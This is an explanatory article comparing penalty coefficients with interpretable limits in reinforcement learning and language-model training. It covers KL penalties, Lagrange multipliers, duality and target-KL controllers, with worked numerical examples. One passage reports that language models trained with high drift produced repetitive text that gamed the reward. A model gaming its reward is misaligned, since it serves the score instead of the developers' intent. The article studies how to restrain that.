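# Safety settings in AI training: interpretable limits versus penalty coefficients

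## What does it mean to give a safety setting a unit?

Safety settings in AI training are numbers developers choose to restrain what a model learns. They appear mostly in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Training on the score alone tends to produce whatever behavior raises it, including behavior nobody wanted, so developers add a restraint. Usually they subtract a penalty, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the score. Alternatively, they set a limit on a measured quantity, such as collisions per thousand trips, and let an algorithm find the weight that meets it.

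Most people can learn something from a collision rate, but a penalty weight of 0.1 or 5 means almost nothing to an outsider who doesn't know the rest of the training run. It is unclear how much this advantage helps people supervise AI better, and much of the evidence is indirect.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of simulated test environments, explains the difference between a penalty and a limit with a self-driving car. The car earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer picks the fine at the start and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In the constrained version, the developer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

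The fine is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the fare. Suppose careless driving lets the car complete twelve trips a day instead of ten but causes one extra collision. At $20 a trip, the carelessness brings in an extra $40, so a $50 fine deters it. If the fare rises to $30, the carelessness brings in an extra $60, and the same fine no longer deters it. A limit of one collision per thousand trips would mean the same thing at either fare, although the fine that enforces it would have to rise with the fare.

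### Terms and notation

| Term | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule, here usually a trained model, that gives the probability of each action or response | π(a∣s), the probability of action a in situation s |
| Reference policy | The trusted or starting model that serves as the baseline for a trained model's drift | π₀(a∣s) |
| Reward | The score that training tries to raise | r(s, a), with average total J_r(π) |
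| Cost | A separate score for harm or rule-breaking, which training should keep low | c(s, a), with average total J_c(π) |
| Penalty coefficient | A fixed weight on a penalty subtracted from the reward | maximize J_r(π) − λ·J_c(π), with λ fixed |
| Limit | A stated level that a measured quantity must not exceed | J_c(π) ≤ d |
| Lagrange multiplier | A penalty weight that an algorithm raises while a limit is broken and lowers while there is slack | λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c(π) − d)) |

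The averages are over many episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. In the driving example, the fares are the reward, each collision adds 1 to the cost, and the fine is λ. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually the whole response. Researchers call a problem with a reward to maximize and limits on expected costs a constrained Markov decision process.

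The last row of the table is the adjustable fine. Its step size, η, sets how fast the fine changes. With a limit of one collision per thousand trips and a step size of $5, the fine goes up by $10 if the car is having three collisions per thousand, and comes down by $2.50 if the rate later drops to half a collision per thousand. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for limits over fixed penalties, points out that a fixed penalty is the same procedure with a step size of zero, so the weight never leaves its starting value. Constrained training therefore still uses a penalty weight, but the developer doesn't have to guess it.

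For language models the penalty is often on drift from the reference policy, and its coefficient then usually goes by the letter β. The measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgments, reports that most implementations of such training still rely on it as of 2026. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves more freedom to chase reward. The definition is

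KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. For each response, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each response by how often the trained policy gives it.

Suppose a model can only refuse a prompt or comply with it. The reference policy refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and after training the split is 50–50. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. If every response the trained policy gives is about 2.72 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is one nat.

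KL divergence changes if the two policies swap places. Going from 50–50 to 90–10 gives 0.37 nats rather than 0.51, which is one reason why, as Lambert notes, it is not a true distance even though practitioners call it one. It also takes no account of what the responses are. If the reference policy complied 90% of the time and the trained policy 50%, the divergence would still be 0.51 nats, but the model would have become more cautious instead of less.

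### Outcomes and instructions

In *Conformal Policy Control* (ICML 2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues state the contrast from the driving example in general terms. A user's goal is declarative, meaning it describes a result, such as keeping risk at or below some level. The usual algorithms take imperative input, meaning a step for the program to carry out, such as bounding the divergence or setting the penalty weight at some value. Without a principled way to translate between the two, the user has to learn by trial and error which instruction produces which outcome, which is a poor way to learn when a bad trial can hurt somebody.

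Ray, Achiam and Amodei had made much the same complaint about using penalties to train simulated robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's post. They saw no invertible map between a safety specification and the correct trade-off parameter that a designer could check before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the robot may not learn anything.

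A safety setting can have a unit without specifying an outcome. Prinster and colleagues class a divergence budget as an instruction, along with the penalty weight. The budget is measured in nats, and someone with access to both the trained model and the trusted model it is compared with can estimate how much of the budget has been used. But hardly anyone cares about nats for their own sake. Developers want a model that does no harm, and they hope that keeping it near a trusted model will achieve this. Prinster and colleagues' method takes a risk tolerance as input, meaning the highest rate or probability of harm that the user accepts. It then calculates from the safe policy's past record how far a new policy may depart from that policy.

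### Three kinds of unit

There are many ways to write a safety limit. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) argued that this variety, and the lack of work on how the formulations relate, make it hard to get a systematic view of the field. Three kinds of unit are enough to show the main differences: distance from a trusted model, expected amount of harm, and probability of harm.

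Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give an early example of a distance in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In one experiment they trained a small language model to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone, and steered it towards a divergence of 8 nats from the starting model. The same divergence seems large when stated for a whole continuation and much smaller when stated per token (a word or piece of a word). At 8 nats, a typical continuation was about 3,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one. Spread evenly over the 24 tokens in each continuation, that is a third of a nat per token, or a factor of 1.4.

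Ray and colleagues set a limit of d = 25 on the expected amount of harm in their experiments. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step on which the robot did something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object, added 1 to the cost. The limit therefore allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot meets it whether it has 25 unsafe steps in every episode or 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest.

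Prinster and colleagues give an example of the remaining kind, a probability of harm. In one set of experiments, a program chose which data records to learn from, and some records were off limits. The risk tolerance was α = 0.2, meaning that on average no more than one choice in five should be an off-limits record. Choosing such a record is a mild harm, so this figure doesn't show how much risk anyone should accept from a medical chatbot.

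When the cost is a yes-or-no event, its average is a probability, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) showed in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for limits on the behavior of video-game characters. For example, 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is a 2.5% chance that a step picked at random is unsafe. The chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe step can be much higher, and would be close to 100% if unsafe steps occurred independently. A developer who cares about whole episodes can instead cap the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level, which Ray and colleagues mention as an extension of the form they used.

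### Choosing, checking and comparing

Advocates of such units often claim that a setting with a unit is easier to choose, check, and compare between developers, without separating these three claims. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, and the following sections test all three.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units, whereas a limit has the same unit as the thing it limits. Roy and colleagues tested guessed penalty weights on a game character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight. With only the first two requirements, this took 49 training runs, two of which produced a character that met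 both and still did its job well. With all three, it took 343 runs, and none succeeded. The grid was coarse, and the team acknowledges that expert knowledge or other search methods would make the weights somewhat easier to find.

The searches show that weights are hard to pick, but they leave open whether people pick limits well. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable limit can also be hard to guess, and cite an earlier team that had to train without any limit first to see what range of costs was normal. To address this, Roy and colleagues count only yes-or-no events, so that the limit is always a share between 0 and 1. The developer then knows what the number means, but still has to decide whether 99% is good enough.

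Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is easier to check because it is a claim about the model that is either true or false. Outsiders can test, report and dispute it, they say, and a developer who loosens it makes a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement, but can pass for routine tuning. Their argument is based on the two formulations, not on a study of auditors at work. They accept that anyone can measure the level a model reached under a fixed penalty, and object only that there is then no stated level to compare it with. If so, much of the benefit comes from declaring a limit rather than from the training method, since a developer could train with a fixed penalty, publish a limit, and let others test the result.

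The setting that is easiest to choose, because its unit is clear, may well take the most data to check. To be 95% confident that a car has fewer than one collision per million trips, a tester needs about three million trips without one. Drift in nats is much quicker to estimate, since every response contributes a reading, but nats have the least obvious link to harm.

Of the uses for a unit, comparing settings between developers has the least support so far. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different divergences from the starting model. This made the models hard to compare, so they steered some runs to a chosen number of nats. Their result is good evidence that the same coefficient can produce different amounts of drift, though it comes from a single team comparing its own runs. Ramirez and colleagues expect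 limits to carry over "more naturally across architectures and tasks" than coefficients do, which is plausible, but they did not compare settings from different companies.

In 2019, OpenAI hoped that developers would eventually use measures of safety in their own assessments, and that governments might use them in standards. A shared unit would help only if developers also shared the definitions behind it. Two companies that both report 8 nats may have started from very different reference models, and a limit of 25 unsafe steps is twice as strict in an episode of 2,000 steps as in one of 1,000.

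## What does a penalty coefficient say, and when does it equal a limit?

A penalty coefficient is an exchange rate. When developers penalize a language model for drifting from its reference policy, training tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward over the responses y that the policy gives. With β = 2, another nat of drift pays for itself only if it raises the average reward by at least 2 points. So β does have a unit, points of reward per nat, but a point of reward can be worth almost anything.

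Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which policy maximizes this objective. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The products π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it. The result is a proper policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

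and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term β · ln Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best policy is therefore the one that makes KL(π‖π*) zero, which is π* itself.

Ideal training multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however varied the reference policy was. Korbak and colleagues interpret ideal training with the penalty as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. They acknowledge that their account gives little help with choosing settings such as β.

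Reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten produces the same policy as dividing β by ten. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Z changes to match. Penalties on cost depend on scale in a similar way. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent had to explore a grid without falling into holes. When the researchers assigned a lower cost to each fall, they needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar behavior.

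### One policy, three descriptions

Suppose the reference policy gives a risky response to some prompt 10% of the time and a safe one otherwise. A badly designed reward gives 1 point for the risky response and 0 for the safe one. The odds of a risky response start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 1, that factor is 2.72, and the share of risky responses rises to about 23%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the share exceeds 99.9%.

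To hold the risky share to 20%, a developer needs odds of 1 to 4, which are 2.25 times the starting odds. Then 1/β must equal ln 2.25, or 0.81, so β is about 1.23. The drift is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044 nats.

| Risky responses | Drift from the reference policy | β if the risky response earns 1 point | β if it earns 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.044 nats | 1.23 | 12.3 |
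| 23% | 0.073 nats | 1 | 10 |
| 45% | 0.41 nats | 0.5 | 5 |
| Over 99.9% | 2.30 nats | 0.1 | 1 |

The developer can reach the 20% policy by setting β to 1.23, by capping drift at 0.044 nats, or by capping the risky share at 20%. These settings produce the same policy until something else in the training run changes. If a colleague multiplies the rewards by ten and leaves β at 1.23, the risky share rises to 99.7%, while either cap still holds it at 20%.

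If the rewards are the original ones but the reference policy gives the risky response 50% of the time instead of 10%, the trained model gives it 69% of the time with β = 1.23 and about 65% of the time with the cap of 0.044 nats. Only the cap on the risky share still gives 20%, and that cap works only if somebody can tell which responses are risky.

### From a limit to a coefficient

The coefficient that matches a limit equals the limit's shadow price, which is the rate at which reward rises as the limit is relaxed. In the example, raising the drift cap from 0.044 to 0.045 nats lets the average reward rise by about 0.0012. That is 1.23 points per nat, which equals the β that produces the same policy. The shadow price falls as the cap loosens, to 1 at 0.073 nats and 0.5 at 0.41 nats.

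A limit that makes no difference has a shadow price of zero. With β fixed at 1, the model settles at 23% risky responses, so adding a cap of 25% changes nothing. A cap of 20% does lower the rate, and enforcing it requires an extra penalty of λ = 0.19 for each risky response. The 20% policy can therefore come from β = 1.23 alone or from β = 1 combined with λ = 0.19. Someone who knows the rewards and β also needs to know the other penalties in the run to work out the policy.

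Shadow prices also help when several limits have different units. *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, proposes using them as penalty weights, partly because they correct for differences in scale.

The general method is Lagrangian duality. Take the problem of maximizing reward J_r(π) while keeping cost J_c(π) at or below d, and fold the limit into the objective:

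L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

For any fixed λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward available within the limit, because a policy that keeps to the limit has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term doesn't lower its score. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound. If that bound equals the best reward available within the limit, the duality gap is zero, and under suitable conditions that λ is the shadow price.

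A fixed coefficient leads to the same policy as a limit if the coefficient equals the shadow price, the duality gap is zero, and only one policy maximizes L at that coefficient. Training also has to find that policy. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that in practice it may not, because their runs with the same β drifted by different amounts.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of problems with limits on expected totals. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the usual guarantee of a zero gap depends on convexity, which reinforcement learning problems generally lack.

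Their proof mixes policies, such as the best one under a limit of 10 unsafe steps and the best one under a limit of 30. Some third policy spends an amount of time on each action in each situation that is the average of those two, so it averages 20 unsafe steps and earns the midpoint of their rewards. The best policy under a limit of 20 must earn at least that much. A graph of the best reward against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and at any limit between the graph's endpoints, a straight line can touch it from above. The slope of that line is the penalty weight for that limit. Weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs, though Paternain and colleagues caution that the relationship between a particular weight and a particular limit is "not trivial".

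The theorem covers policies of any form, including ones that no neural network can represent. For networks, the paper shows that the gap is at most proportional to the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. It notes that most networks in the constrained reinforcement learning literature can't imitate arbitrary policies closely, because they output only an average action and sometimes its spread. In a small test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge 99% of the time. The gap almost vanished when the program found the exact best route for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly when the program took one approximate learning step at a time, and it grew when the agent had only a coarse map.

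A gap can also occur when the limit must hold in the worst case over several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example with a positive gap that disappears when only one environment is possible.

### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

If the duality gap is zero, the best multiplier gives the correct value for the highest reward achievable within the limit, but training with that multiplier can still produce a policy that breaks the limit.

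The 10% example shows why, if the developer drops the drift penalty and keeps only the 20% cap. Each risky response adds 1 point to the score, and the penalty subtracts λ. The best policy is therefore to always give the risky response if λ is below 1 and never to give it if λ is above 1. At the shadow price, which is exactly 1, every policy gets the same score, so the objective doesn't rank the 20% policy above any other.

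Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), the same four researchers who proved the zero gap, found the same problem in a less artificial task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as it can in a base between them. It can solve the task by choosing at random between its two available moves at each step. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the best policy returns to base as often as possible, which is half the time, and nothing forces it to divide the other half properly between the two regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies tie.

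This happens because a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas a problem with limits may need randomness. A 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that good multipliers are enough "the scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy wins Alice the same amount on average. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. She therefore has to play at random too, even though she gains nothing by it against Bob's current strategy.

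Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by continuing to adjust the multipliers while the agent is in use. The agent observes the current multipliers and switches between policies as they change. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, even if none of the policies it uses would do so alone. In the paper's simulation, the agent alternated between leaving a region at once and staying there. If a developer stopped such a process at an arbitrary point and released the current policy, that policy might be far from meeting the limit.

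The relative speed of the two updates matters too. In the blog post's simulation with two actions, the policy settled on the right answer when the multiplier adapted faster than the policy, but swung between its extremes when the policy adapted faster. According to the post, nearly all papers that separated the two speeds had the policy adapt faster.

Drift penalties remove the ties because, when β is above zero, the formula for π* gives exactly one best policy for each set of weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues confirm that the ordinary multiplier method recovers the right policy when the best policy is unique. Language model training with a KL penalty should therefore avoid this failure to the extent that it gets close to the ideal policy.

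### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues make the fullest argument for replacing fixed penalties with limits. They grant that a fixed penalty can stand in for a limit in convex problems if the developer knows the correct coefficient, but object that deep learning problems are rarely convex and that developers rarely know the coefficient.

Their counterexample has a single variable, an angle x between 0° and 90°. The task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. With a fixed penalty, the task becomes minimizing cos x + c · sin x, where c is the coefficient. This sum is 1 at 0° and c at 90°, and its minimum is always at one of those two ends. A coefficient below 1 leads to 90°, where sin x is double the limit. A coefficient above 1 leads to 0°, where sin x is 0 and satisfies the limit, but cos x is the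 worst possible. The Lagrange multiplier at the right answer is 0.58, and using it as the coefficient still leads to 90°.

This is consistent with the zero-gap theorem, because Paternain and colleagues allow a policy to randomize. Choosing between 0° and 90° by coin flip makes sin x and cos x each average 0.5, which meets the limit on average and beats 0.87. Whether randomizing is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. A limit on average harm permits it, but a limit on model size doesn't if the model must always fit in a phone's memory.

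The simplest adjustable penalty also fails on the counterexample. With the plain multiplier update, the angle either oscillated around the right answer or got stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at all eight limits they tried, but only after damping the updates so that the multiplier responded to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. They acknowledge that damping adds settings to tune, and that constrained training of large networks may oscillate or diverge. They see these problems as a reason to improve constrained methods, since a fixed penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. The example proves that a suitable coefficient does not always exist, but it can't show how often that happens in real training.

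In their next experiment, a suitable coefficient did exist, but finding it took seven full training runs. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They began with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections in use, and then repeatedly tried a value between the two coefficients that had come closest to the target. They ended with a coefficient of 0.221, which left 50.5% in use, within their one-point tolerance. They cite an earlier paper, which shares two authors with theirs, as evidence that a constrained method can meet the limit in one run.

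The accuracy figures for this experiment don't support Ramirez and colleagues' claim that overshooting the limit hurts performance. The sparsest network classified 99.97% of its training examples correctly, the same share as the densest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed penalties are often an adequate baseline and that moderate tuning may be enough. Seven short runs take little compute for a network this small, but seven runs of a large language model would be expensive.

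A third experiment compared how sensitive the two methods are to the number chosen for each. The task was to separate 400 points into two equal classes while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. The researchers tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. None of the 20 coefficients brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54% and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75%. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to reach the value it needed in time. Overshooting the target reduced accuracy in this experiment. The penalized model that came closest to the target classified 74% of the points correctly, compared with 84% for the constrained model at the target.

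The score of 15 to 0 depends partly on the spacing of the grid. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at around 1.83, between two of the coefficients tested, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer search might well find a coefficient that works. But the experiment does support their main point, that a coefficient is harder to tune than a step size. The coefficient determines which answer training reaches, so it has to be nearly exact, while a wide range of step sizes will work because the step size affects how quickly training gets there.

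Adjusting the multiplier added little time. In the classification task, the median run took 5.40 seconds with a fixed penalty and 5.68 seconds with a multiplier (5.2% longer). In a sparsity task, the times were 8.17 and 8.30 minutes (1.6% longer). Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs. At that speed, seven fixed-penalty runs of the sparsity task would take 57 minutes. The comparison leaves out engineering effort, and the team accepts that fixed penalties fit more easily into standard training software. None of these experiments involved a language model or a measure of harm.

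Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalty coefficients weaken accountability because lowering one can pass for routine tuning. This would be true even if tuning took no effort. For example, the developers of a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally could accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

The reward-scale problem makes this argument stronger than they claim. In the 10% example, multiplying the rewards by ten raised the risky share from 20% to 99.7% without any change to β. An auditor who checked only β would have missed the increase. However, they concede that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. They rightly add that penalties are no better, but the public may be more likely to mistake a stated limit for a guarantee.

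### The case for fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits only for non-negotiable requirements. They consider a penalty more natural for soft preferences and for proxy measures with no clear threshold. In these cases, a limit would draw a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable where the problem has none. Drift from a reference policy is arguably one of these cases, since few people could say why 8 nats is fine and 9 is too many.

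Penalties also make sense if somebody knows how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a breach. If reward and cost are both measured in dollars and a breach does $50 of damage, a $50 penalty makes the system prevent a breach only when doing so costs less than $50. A limit would achieve this only if the developer had already worked out the best number of breaches.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) tests this idea on the heating and cooling of buildings. It compares two controllers that use the same model and solver, one with the comfort requirement as a limit and the other with a penalty for discomfort. The benchmark's scoring rule gives comfort a weight of 0.6, at which the limit does as well as a well-tuned penalty. If the weight were below the shadow price, about 0.15, a penalty with a suitable coefficient would score better, because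 comfort would then be worth less than it costs to provide.

The same study shows that a tuned coefficient can work poorly in buildings it wasn't tuned on. The best penalty beat the limit by 0.2% on the buildings used to choose it, but on 48 other buildings the same coefficient did 3.9% worse than the limit overall. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix and equally well in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Shadow prices vary with the building and the climate, so a penalty is safe in a new building only if its coefficient is well above all of them, in which case it behaves just like a limit.

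Economists have studied a similar choice in the regulation of firms. A government that wants less pollution can tax it, which fixes a price, or cap it, which fixes a quantity. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) starts from the premise that, with full knowledge and the usual convexity assumptions, the two are interchangeable, since for any cap there is a tax that produces the same result. The choice matters only because regulators must commit before they know what the cleanup will cost.

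Suppose each additional ton of pollution a factory removes costs it $2 more than the last and benefits the public by $1 less. The regulator sets a tax or a cap at the level where it expects the cost of removing one more ton to equal the benefit, but every ton turns out to cost $10 more to remove than expected. Ideally, the factory would remove 3.3 tons fewer than planned. Under the tax it removes 5 tons fewer, and under the cap it removes the planned amount, so the tax comes closer to the ideal. If the slopes are swapped, so that costs rise by $1 a ton and benefits fall by $2, the ideal is still 3.3 tons fewer, but the factory removes 10 tons fewer under the tax, so the cap comes closer.

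Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ² · (C″ + B″) / (2 · C″²),

where σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. With a typical error of $10, the tax is better by $12.50 with the original slopes and worse by $50 once they are swapped. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula, provided that it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it hurts both methods equally. With several firms whose costs vary independently, the case for a price gets stronger, since the firms that can clean up cheaply then do more of the work. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same comparison of slopes still picks the better instrument for each of several governments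 whose pollution affects the others, as long as their uncertainties are independent.

Setting a quantity works better than setting a price when small misses do great damage, as when a little more pollution makes a river unfit for swimming. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because some could do it far more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would be efficient, but nobody would know in advance how many planes would turn up, and too few would be a disaster. In his formula, a price can also be disastrously worse than a quantity in many more situations than it can be hugely better. He thought this would lead planners to prefer quantities when they are unsure of the slopes.

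## How does training to a target KL work?

To train to a target KL, the developer chooses an amount of drift and an algorithm finds the β that produces that drift. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller simple enough to work through by hand.

### The controller

At intervals during training, the program estimates the current divergence from the reference policy and compares it with the target. It computes a relative error, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2:

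e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ).

Then it multiplies the penalty coefficient:

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, say from 0.100 to 0.102. The higher β penalizes drift slightly more, so training pulls the model back a little. A measured KL of 6.6 nats gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A measured KL of 3 nats gives an error of −0.5, which clipping changes to −0.2, so β falls by 2%.

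Clipping keeps one bad reading from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow. At 2% per update, β needs about 35 updates to double and 117 to grow tenfold, as it would have to if somebody multiplied all the rewards by ten. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, so a controller that updates once per batch has plenty of time to adjust.

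Changing β by a percentage is convenient because you don't need to know beforehand whether the right β is near 0.01 or near 10. The step size of an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, like the $5 in the driving example, has to suit the scale of the reward.

A target also differs from a limit in how it affects a model that has drifted less than the set amount. With a limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no further effect, but with a target, the controller keeps lowering the penalty on drift until the model moves further away. That suited Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted to compare models at equal distances. It would suit a developer less well if the best model were at 4 nats and the target were 6.

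Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. The human judges in both tasks rated only style, so the team relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic. For summaries they went back to a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The controller still leaves some tuning to do. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers trained with an adaptive β but still searched for a good starting value, between 0.2 and 0.4. They discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20 because, in their experience, high divergence went with repetitive text that gamed the reward.

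The controller can also react too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to fall partway through a run with adaptive control. The paper attributes this to the penalty, which grew until it outweighed the reward because the model had already drifted far. Without any KL control, both reward and drift ended up higher.

A more elaborate controller can respond to the trend in drift as well as its current level. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which is standard in industrial control, combines the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If drift is too high but already falling, it can raise β by less than if drift were still rising. Zhou (2026) used one in *Pixelis*, a model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools, such as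 one that zooms in and one that reads text. The target is an average of 0.15 nats per token, and the controller is meant to keep drift between 0.10 and 0.20.

Zhou reports that drift stayed below 0.2 nats per token with the safeguards on. Without them, drift rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is evidence that Pixelis needed some restraint, but it doesn't show that a PID controller works better than a well-chosen fixed β.

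### Total drift and drift per update

Pixelis uses a different reference policy in each phase of training. During reinforcement learning, the reference is the model from before that phase. Later, when the model keeps learning from questions it receives in use, the reference is a moving average of its recent versions. The same KL corridor then limits how fast the model changes, but no longer limits how far it ends up from where it began.

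"Target KL" has the same ambiguity. Ziegler and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that tries to keep each update small. In PPO software, a setting called "target KL" usually refers to the divergence since the last update, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats refers to the divergence from the starting model.

A policy can drift far in total even when each update is tightly limited. Suppose each update moves the policy by 0.01 nats. After 100 updates in random directions, the total is about 1 nat. If the updates all point the same way, the total grows with the square of their number and can reach about 100 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports roughly this quadratic growth in language models trained with PPO and no penalty on total drift.

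The best early argument for KL limits over KL penalties concerned drift per update. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, pointed out that reward and KL are on an arbitrary relative scale, which makes a penalty weight hard to choose. They replaced the weight with a limit, ε, on how far an improved policy may move from the current one. The improved policy has the same form as π* in the previous section: it multiplies each action's current probability by exp(Q/η), where Q is the total reward expected after that action and η plays the part of β. For a single situation, the algorithm finds η by minimizing

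g(η) = η · ε + η · ln E[exp(Q/η)],

where the average is over the current policy's actions. If every reward is ten times larger, so is the best η, and the policy stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues' controller approaches the right weight in small steps, whereas this method solves for it at each update.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same optimization settings in all their experiments, apart from the number of samples collected between updates, on tasks as complex as controlling a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. *SPO* (2024), which describes a later algorithm with the same kind of limit, reports that ε was "far easier" to choose than a weight and that one value worked in every environment the team tried. These are developers' accounts of their own tuning, but they fit the mathematics. They are weaker evidence about total drift, where the right value may depend on the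 task.

### Counting nats

The definition of KL divergence sums over all possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues' model chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Programs therefore sample some responses from the trained policy and average an estimate. For each response, let w = π₀(y)/π(y), the probability under the reference policy divided by the probability under the trained policy. The three common estimators are

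k1 = −ln w,  k2 = ½ · (ln w)²,  k3 = w − 1 − ln w.

The model in the earlier example refused 90% of the time before training and 50% after, so the true divergence is 0.51 nats.

| Sampled response | w | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.8 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Compliance | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

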